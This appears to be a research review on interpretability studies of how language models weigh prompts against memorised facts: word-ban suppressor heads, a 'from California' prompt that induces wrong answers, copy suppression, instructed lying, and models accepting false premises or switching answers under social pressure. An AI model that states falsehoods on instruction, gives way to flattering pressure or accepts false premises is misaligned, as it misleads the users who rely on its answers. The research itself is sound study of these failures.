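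Wang and colleagues looked for words that attract suppressor heads even when nothing forbids them. One head, L27H29, tends to attend to "California". In the prompt that asks about the Golden Gate Bridge and forbids the word "floor", they changed "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California". "San Francisco" became the top answer, and the probability of the correct answer fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, even though mentioning a word ordinarily makes a model more likely to repeat it.

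The two added words cut the odds of the correct answer from about 26 (96.3/3.7) to about 0.215 (17.7/82.3), a factor of about 121. On a logarithmic scale, that is about two thirds of the effect of an average ban on the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues then undid the failure step by step, by restoring the outputs that the most important components had before the change:

| Restored components | Probability of "California" | Odds | Odds multiplied by |
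|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 0.215 | |
| Top suppressor head | 37.3% | 0.595 | 2.8 |
| Top three suppressor heads | 59.9% | 1.49 | 2.5 |
| Three heads and four MLP layers | 94.3% | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| Original prompt | 96.3% | 26.0 | 1.6 |

Restoring one head was enough to make "California" the top answer again. The three heads recover 42 percentage points and the MLP layers 34, so the heads seem to matter more by that measure. But the MLP layers raise the odds more, elevenfold compared with sevenfold for the heads. The split could change if the MLP layers were restored first, because the effects don't simply add up. Still, the MLP layers account for much of the failure, and Wang and colleagues did not analyse them.

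It is also unclear how much the failure depends on the ban. A prompt that included "from California" but forbade nothing would help test this. If the correct answer fell just as far, the heads would be suppressing repeated words in general, and the instruction about "floor" would contribute little to the failure.

The same change broke the 13B model in a different way. The added words changed its top answer from "California", at 93.9% probability, to "Sure thing!", at 47.5%, which is neither a state nor a single word. Another prompt that described the model as an assistant "to Trump" and asked for the 45th President of the United States also caused a failure.

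Wang and colleagues found no such failure in the 70B model, but they searched it less closely. They tried variations on prompts that had worked before, whereas they found the original attack by studying individual heads in detail, which they did only on the 7B. The larger model may suppress words more reliably, or it may fail on words that nobody has tried.

An automated search could settle much of this without inspecting heads. For each of the 2,634 facts, a researcher could forbid an irrelevant word, mention the correct answer somewhere harmless in the prompt, and count how often the model stops giving that answer. Running this test on all three model sizes would give a failure rate for each size instead of a few examples.

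### Whether the behaviour has a short explanation

Wang and colleagues suggest that the way Llama-2 avoids a word may be "computationally irreducible", Stephen Wolfram's term for a system whose behaviour nobody can predict except by running it step by step. If so, a faithful explanation would be about as complicated as the relevant parts of the model. They call this sobering, because a task with such an easy solution ought to be among the easiest to explain.

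One reader objected that the California example supports the opposite conclusion. The researchers had studied the heads, used what they saw to predict that a harmless mention would cause a failure, and then produced one. On this view, finding the rule counts as understanding even if the rule is faulty.

The researchers agreed, provided that understanding means predicting some non-trivial part of the behaviour. They had meant something stricter, a description that always predicts the model's most likely next word and fits in a 100-page paper. They doubt this is possible, because the attack works on some prompts and not on others, and they don't think 100 pages could hold the rule that separates them. They also corrected a sentence the reader had relied on. It implied that the heads favour correct answers, but the researchers had searched exhaustively for whatever each head attends to most.

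The evidence for the reader is good but limited. The prediction was specific and ran against the usual effect of mentioning a word, and restoring the heads behind it reversed much of the failure. But the published examples are successes, and a predictive rule must also be judged on its misses. A proper test would be to predict which facts the model will get wrong when particular words are added, then report how many predictions were correct.

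The researchers' inference that failure implies complexity is weaker, since a system can fail because its rule is too simple. For example, a calendar program that treats every fourth year as a leap year gets 1900 wrong, but its rule is shorter than the correct one. The rule "lower any word that these heads attend to" is also short, and it covers the California example.

The description is long because it must specify which words attract each head. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a table of how strongly each token attracts each of the 28 heads would have about 900,000 entries. That is far too many for a paper, though far fewer than the model's 6.7 billion parameters. Even this table would be incomplete, because earlier layers change a word's representation before it reaches the suppressor heads. Wang and colleagues found that these changes are critical for L18H9, the strongest suppressor,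 to attend fully to the forbidden word.

Their best evidence is how erratic the attack is. On their own copy of the 7B model, the California prompt produced "San Francisco", while a copy hosted by another company produced "Bay", possibly because the prompt was put together slightly differently. This sensitivity makes a complete description harder, but it may also come partly from words having nearly equal probabilities. If one word has a probability of 38% and another 36%, their scores differ by only about 0.05, so a description that predicted every score to within 0.1 would still sometimes pick the wrong word. Most people would call that description excellent, but it would fail the 100-page standard.

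Wang and colleagues themselves have a short, reliable rule for ordinary competing prompts, which is that the model gives its next distinct answer. The rule describes what the ban does, but it doesn't explain recall, because using it requires running the model without the ban. The dispute is then about how many exceptions the rule needs and whether they follow a pattern. Wang and colleagues didn't count the exceptions. They acknowledge that failing to find a pattern can't prove that none exists, since no general method can establish the shortest possible description of a behaviour.

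### Whether the researchers divided the model into the wrong parts

Another possible reason for the mess, according to Wang and colleagues, is that attention heads and MLP layers are the wrong units to analyze. They compare this to reconstructing a Haskell program from its machine code as C++, which would give an accurate but needlessly hard-to-follow result.

An MLP layer is an especially coarse unit. In the 7B model, each one contains 11,008 neurons. Each neuron produces a single number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. For years, many researchers considered neurons a poor unit too, because a single neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated things. They used the learned features of sparse autoencoders instead.

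Several works from 2026 argue for going back to neurons as the unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. It also introduced a method for tracing a behaviour to the neurons that cause it.

The essay that drew the most attention was *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many responses that seem unrelated have a common history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" as training went on, and finally the phrase "do it yourself",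 which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's and Cammarata's estimates don't necessarily conflict, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

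Anthropic published related work in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output, as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases.

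They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. So a behaviour that involves many parts can still be interpretable.

Cammarata's essay is about what neurons do in general, and Shone and Dunlap studied ordinary recall. Neither work examined forbidden words or instructions to lie, but they give a reason to try again with smaller parts.

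Breaking the components into neurons would help explain only some of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, defines a neuron as a unit inside an MLP layer. Attention heads have no neurons in this sense, so this approach would not break down the 28 heads on Wang and colleagues' list, or any of Campbell and colleagues' 46 heads or Huan and colleagues' 12.

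The "John" neuron showed the value of looking at outputs as well as inputs, and that lesson partly applies to heads. The top suppressor heads vary widely in which words they attend to, but they mostly make those words less likely. This explains what the heads do but not when they do it. In the California example, they wrongly suppressed a word that the prompt hadn't forbidden.

The prospects are better for the seven MLP layers, though they contain far more parts, about 77,000 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised one Qwen model's prediction error by 2.9%. Unlike Llama-2, that model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token.

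The saving seems to be smaller in models built like Llama-2. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. At those shares, the seven layers in Llama-2-7B would need between 17,000 and 29,000 neurons for each prediction, and only some of these would relate to the ban.

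This also casts doubt on the finding that about 35 components are enough at every size of Llama-2. An MLP layer counts as one component whether it has 11,008 neurons, as in the 7B model, or 28,672, as in the 70B, so the suppression might well involve more neurons in larger models.

Arora and colleagues' method could test whether the behaviour is simpler to explain in terms of neurons. A researcher would trace, across many facts, which neurons in the seven layers suppress the correct answer when the prompt forbids it. If the same few hundred neurons did so for states, sports and languages, Wang and colleagues probably used the wrong units. If each fact involved a different set, dividing the model more finely would mostly have produced a longer list of parts. The California prompt would be a good second test, because a rule based on those neurons should also predict the failure there.

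## Is the contest the same when the prompt states a falsehood without ordering one?

A prompt can also contradict a learned fact without asking for a wrong answer. If it states that Google developed the iPhone and then asks who developed it, the model can repeat "Google" or recall "Apple". If models had one general mechanism for weighing the prompt against memory, the components that enforce a ban or produce an instructed lie should also affect the answer here.

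The two cases differ in which answer the prompt contains. An instruction that forbids the true answer includes that answer, while a false statement gives a wrong one that the model can copy. An attention head that lowers the score of whatever word it attends to would therefore favour a wrong answer in the first case and the right answer in the second.

### Redefining the iPhone

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, set up this conflict with 10,000 facts. Each prompt states a false version of a fact, then repeats the sentence without its last word, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, and the larger Pythia-6.9B. Neither was trained to follow instructions, so "Redefine" may not have worked as an order.

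GPT-2 preferred the false word on 96% of the prompts. To find the parts responsible, Ortu and colleagues calculated what each one adds directly to the scores of the two words:

Δ = score added to the false word − score added to the true word

Δ is positive when a head favours the copied falsehood and negative when it favours the fact. Several heads in layers 7, 9 and 10 had large positive values. Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied about 70% of all the negative contributions.

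Those two heads attended mainly to the false word and lowered its score, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average. They had no particular effect on the true word, although one might have expected them to attend to "iPhone" and raise the score of "Apple".

Removing both attention heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying the heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share to about 50%, although this changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention values. In Pythia, the same change to three values raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

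### Falsehoods or copies

Ortu and colleagues describe these heads as supporting the "factual mechanism", which could suggest that the heads detect falsehoods. An earlier study of L10H7 gives a simpler explanation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined what this head does on ordinary web text and found a process with three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
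2. The head attends back to that word.
3. The head lowers the word's score, which makes other continuations, such as "war", more likely.

This process accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. When the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most, and this holds for 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. None of the steps depends on whether the repeated word would be true.

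In 2025, two groups at the University of Amsterdam re-examined the redefinition experiment. Both reproduced its main results in GPT-2 and Pythia but disputed what those results mean.

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative test by replacing the false statement with the true one. The prompt then stated that Apple developed the iPhone and began the same sentence again. Strengthening the heads still lowered the share of correct answers, which would be unexpected if they suppressed only falsehoods. In GPT-2, multiplying the heads' attention by five lowered the share to below 90%, and multiplying it by ten lowered it to below 70%. Pythia also fell below 70% at ten, and its wrong answers were mostly words like "the" and "also".

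The heads therefore seem to suppress copying in general. The test amplifies them well beyond their normal strength, so it is better evidence of the direction of their effect than of its size in an unaltered model. The effect seems specific to these heads, because strengthening random heads in the same layers by up to ten times left GPT-2 mostly repeating the falsehood on the original prompts.

Campregher and colleagues also questioned how much the experiment involves memory. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contains the right answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft", so the model can copy either answer from the prompt. With the two heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the right answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. On 45% of the others it gave neither the true word nor the false one, so suppressing a falsehood evidently doesn't ensure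 that the model gives the fact instead.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, by the other group, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), reports a further problem with the data. The original study was meant to include only facts GPT-2 could complete correctly, but the model's top answer was right on just 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. The effect remained on a properly filtered set, where strengthening the heads fivefold raised factual answers from 5% to 46%.

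Changing individual attention heads had a much weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues tried disabling the head that most favoured the false word and, separately, strengthening two that favoured the fact, but factual answers rose only from 15% to 22%. The newer model may use more heads to choose between the two answers, or the method may miss heads that affect the answer through later layers.

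The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the attention heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the repeated sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 gave the factual answer on 49.8% of a separately filtered set without any intervention. Replacing "Redefine" with another word had a far smaller effect, and the share of factual answers ranged from 1.9% for "Review" to 6.4% for "Assess". Much of GPT-2's apparent tendency to follow the false statement therefore came from the prompt containing almost the same sentence twice.

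### Suppression under a ban and after a redefinition

The results from GPT-2 and Llama-2 look like opposites if one asks what happens to the truth, but much alike if one asks what happens to the word in the prompt:

| Prompt | Word the heads attend to | Their effect on its score | Answer this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids "California", the correct answer | "California" | Lower it | A wrong one |
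| States that Google developed the iPhone | "Google" | Lower it | The right one |
| States that Apple developed the iPhone | "Apple" | Lower it | A wrong one |

Copy suppression would also explain two of the odder results from Llama-2. The suppressor heads attend more to a forbidden word when it is the answer the model would otherwise give, as step 2 predicts. Copy suppression would also explain why adding "from California" to a prompt causes a failure, since the model is then about to repeat a word from earlier in the text.

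One of Wang and colleagues' experiments fits copy suppression less well. If the model is about to output "California", a copy-suppression head should attend to "California" and largely ignore "Florida". But when they exchanged queries between runs, L18H9, the strongest suppressor, attended to either forbidden word about equally. This head may be responding to whether a word is forbidden, regardless of what the model is about to output.

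Another difference is that the copying heads usually determine the answer in GPT-2, while the suppressors did in the Llama-2 experiments. Because the two models also differ in size, training and prompt format, comparing them can't show whether Llama-2's suppressors are adapted copy-suppression heads.

An experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 could, because its 28 suppressor heads are already known. A researcher would keep the question about the Golden Gate Bridge and change only an earlier sentence, which would do one of the following:

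- forbid "California"
- state that the bridge is in California
- state that the bridge is in Nevada
- mention California in passing
- mention a state that the model has no reason to predict

For each prompt, the researcher would switch off the 28 heads together and measure the change in the score of the state the prompt names. As a control, the researcher would repeat the test with 28 randomly chosen heads.

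If the heads suppress copying in general, switching them off should make "California" more likely in the first, second and fourth prompts and "Nevada" more likely in the third, but barely affect the unexpected state. If they suppress any word they attend to, switching them off should make the unexpected state more likely too. If they suppress only banned words, switching them off should have an effect only in the first prompt. The result could also be mixed, with L18H9 suppressing banned words and other heads suppressing copying, so the researcher should repeat the test on single heads.

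Switching heads off can give misleading results, however. McDougall and colleagues found that when they removed GPT-2's main copying heads in one task, the copy-suppression heads had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the compensation elsewhere in the model. The proposed test should therefore include patching in both directions.

### A single setting for context and memory

Even if different heads carry out bans and resist false statements, an earlier part of the model could control both. The best evidence for this comes from *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024). The prompts give a false context, such as "Paris is in England", and ask where Paris is. An added instruction tells the model either to ignore the context or to use only the context.

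Minder and colleagues trained instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 on this task until the models gave the right answer under both instructions 85% to 95% of the time. Since the two prompts differ only in the instruction, patching between them shows where the model represents which source to use. In each model, they found a single direction in one layer that controls the choice. Shifting the activity back and forth along this direction switches the model's answer between "England" and "France".

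The same direction also worked in versions of the models without the extra training, including base models, and on prompts that didn't say which source to use. So the training probably didn't create the control, and instructions about context seem to act on something that also affects the answer when a prompt states a falsehood without telling the model to use it.

But in this task the prompt always supplies one of the two answers. The direction might control only how readily the model copies from the context, which wouldn't help a model that has to invent a wrong capital for Australia. When the prompt forbids a word, it isn't clear which setting of the direction would help, because that word is both the answer the model recalls and a word in the prompt.

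Llama-3.1-8B would be a good model for testing this, because researchers have also studied how it lies on instruction. They could tell it to lie about Australia's capital, then shift its internal activity towards answering from memory. If it answered "Canberra", the same control would also affect instructed lies. If it kept lying but stopped repeating false statements from its prompts, the two conflicts would have at least partly separate controls.

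### Size, phrasing and further training

If a model has a general tendency to follow the prompt over its memory, or the reverse, its behaviour should show that tendency fairly consistently. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families. Most of their prompts are about capitals. One, for example, states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for Poland's capital. The 47,299 prompts about capitals cover 218 countries, and smaller sets cover five other kinds of fact, such as athletes' sports and books' authors.

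Larger models more often gave the remembered answer despite the false statement. The rank correlation between size and reliance on memory was 0.53 across all six kinds of fact. Missing knowledge explains part of this correlation, because the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name the books' authors even without a false statement. The correlation was still 0.48 for capitals, which most of the models can name reliably.

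Larger Qwen3.5 models generally follow instructions to give wrong answers more often than smaller ones do, while larger Qwen3 models tend to give less weight to a prompt that only states a falsehood. These results are hard to reconcile with a single preference for or against the prompt. Larger models may be better at distinguishing instructions from claims. The comparison is only suggestive, because it involves different models and because the larger Llama-3.1 model complied with a deceptive prompt less than the smaller one.

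In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) found that the answers Pythia and GPT-2 give depend strongly on how often the country and city appear in training text. When Fouilhé and colleagues retested this, models relied more on memory for frequently mentioned countries in 17 of the 31 cases, but the effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3 models trained on about 120 times as much text as Pythia, so they may have learned even obscure capitals well. The frequency measure also came from general text and may not match Qwen's training data closely.

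Phrasing had the largest effect. After the false statement, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B recalled the true capital on:

- 0% of prompts that asked a question and left space for an answer
- 71% of prompts that began the sentence again ("The capital of Poland is")
- 95% of prompts that put "Of course" before that sentence

For GPT-2, by contrast, a question had made recall more likely. Perhaps Qwen treats a question after a statement as a reading exercise, in which the answer should come from the text, while GPT-2 mostly responds to the loss of the repeated sentence. Either way, a test with one template is weak evidence of whether a model relies on its memory.

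In the Pythia models, the researchers also changed the false statement to a denial, such as "The capital of Poland is not London." The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, still answered with the named city about as often as before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the share of such answers fell by 42 percentage points. A small model can therefore copy a word regardless of the sentence's meaning, which would also make it harder for the model to obey a ban on using that word.

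Further training of the base models lowered reliance on memory by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 points in the Reasoning versions of Ministral, but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text without its usual chat format and scored only the first ten tokens. This makes the models comparable, but it prevents the reasoning models from reasoning and may not reflect how any of the trained models responds to users.

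### False premises in ordinary tasks

Users often include mistakes in their requests without asking the model to accept them. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, collected 300 requests with a false premise. One was for the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, though the car launched in 2012. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date when it received the request alone. It described a 2008 debut when the user also claimed to be writing a literature review, asked for LaTeX formatting and told the model to keep to the outline.

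The headline result is that such additions suppressed between 19% and 90% of the corrections that eight models otherwise made. But this counts a correction as suppressed if the model went along with the premise in any of up to ten versions of the request. The rates for a single version are much lower. These are the percentages of premises that the models accepted without any hedge:

| Model | Request alone | One version with additions | Any of up to ten versions* |
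|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.7 | 30.0 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.3 | 60.0 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3 | 58.3 | 82.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.0 | 50.0 | 81.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 31.0 |

*Of the premises that the model corrected when it received the request alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's result depends heavily on how attempts are counted. If a model goes along with a false premise 4% of the time and its attempts are independent, it would do so at least once in ten attempts on about 34% of premises (1 − 0.96¹⁰), close to the 31% observed.

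Some of the additions also told the model how to answer. Telling the model about the user's work raised acceptance by only 0.4 points on average, while a mild instruction to stick to the request raised it by 10.1. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to state the premise as fact without caveats, it accepted 90% of the premises, compared with 10% when the prompt had only a word limit. Telling a model to state a false premise as fact comes close to ordering a falsehood. Adding an order to ignore safety guidelines lowered acceptance to 38%, perhaps because the model had been trained to resist manipulation.

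Chen and colleagues tested whether the models still register the error by examining 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected in one form and accepted in the other. The model's activity at the words of the false claim was nearly identical in both forms. It also gave those words about the same probability (the correlation was 0.96). They conclude that the model registers the error but doesn't act on it.

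This evidence is weaker than it looks. The instruction to keep to the request usually comes after the false claim, so it can't change the model's activity during the claim, which depends only on earlier words. The correlation also compares the same words in two settings, so it would probably be high for true claims as well. The evidence doesn't address what the model represents when it begins to reply.

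In the early layers, attention from that point to the false claim was only about 0.6 times as strong in the longer requests as in the short ones. Length could account for some of this drop, because attention has to cover more words. In later layers, however, the claim received more than twice as much attention in the longer requests, which length can't explain. The model apparently attends to the claim again after it has begun to settle on accepting it.

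Adding the average difference between the two forms to the model's activity restored 58.2% of the lost corrections. This worked best at layer 11 of 32, about as deep as the layers that matter for instructed lying in Llama-3.1-8B. As with the steering experiments on lying, the added difference may work by cancelling the instruction. Adding it also lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 78% to 61%.

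### When someone endorses the wrong answer

A prompt can also attribute the false answer to a person. Giving up a correct answer under this social pressure is called factual sycophancy. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured it in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered the true answer and a plausible false one. The researchers kept only questions on which the model preferred the true answer under a neutral prompt, then added one of 13 kinds of social framing, which gave about 147,000 observations.

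The models switched to the false answer in 55% of cases when an expert endorsed it and in 46% when a random person did. When the user suggested it, the rate was 17% if the user was very unsure and 47% if very sure. Five framings that endorsed no answer, such as the user claiming to be a professor, changed fewer than 1% of answers. Every endorsement has to identify the false answer, so copying could contribute to the switching rate for each endorsement, but it can't explain why those rates differ so much.

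De Marez and colleagues separate two reasons why a model might resist. One is a strong initial preference for the truth, which they call the truth margin. The other is a weak response to pressure:

truth margin = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer), under a neutral prompt

The model switches answers when pressure lowers this difference by more than the margin, so pressure of a fixed strength, such as a ban, works on only some questions.

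Instruction tuning mainly increased the margin, by a median of 10.75. On the same questions, the rate of switching fell from 23.3% in base models to 16.3% in their instruction-tuned versions. The improvement is modest because only answers near the threshold can switch. When the prompt offered a bribe for the wrong answer, for example, the tuned models kept 327 answers that the base models had given up, but gave up 301 that the base models had kept. Relative to their larger margins, the tuned models were not detectably less sensitive to pressure. Among models below 7 billion parameters, tuning didn't reliably help, and where it made results worse, it often made them much worse.

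In instruction-tuned models, the margin also grew with size, by a median of 7.68 from the smallest to the largest model in a family, while sensitivity to pressure fell slightly. That makes it more plausible that greater confidence explains Llama-3.1-70B's poor compliance with the order to lie. But the models here were responding to someone's opinion, and they might respond quite differently to an order.
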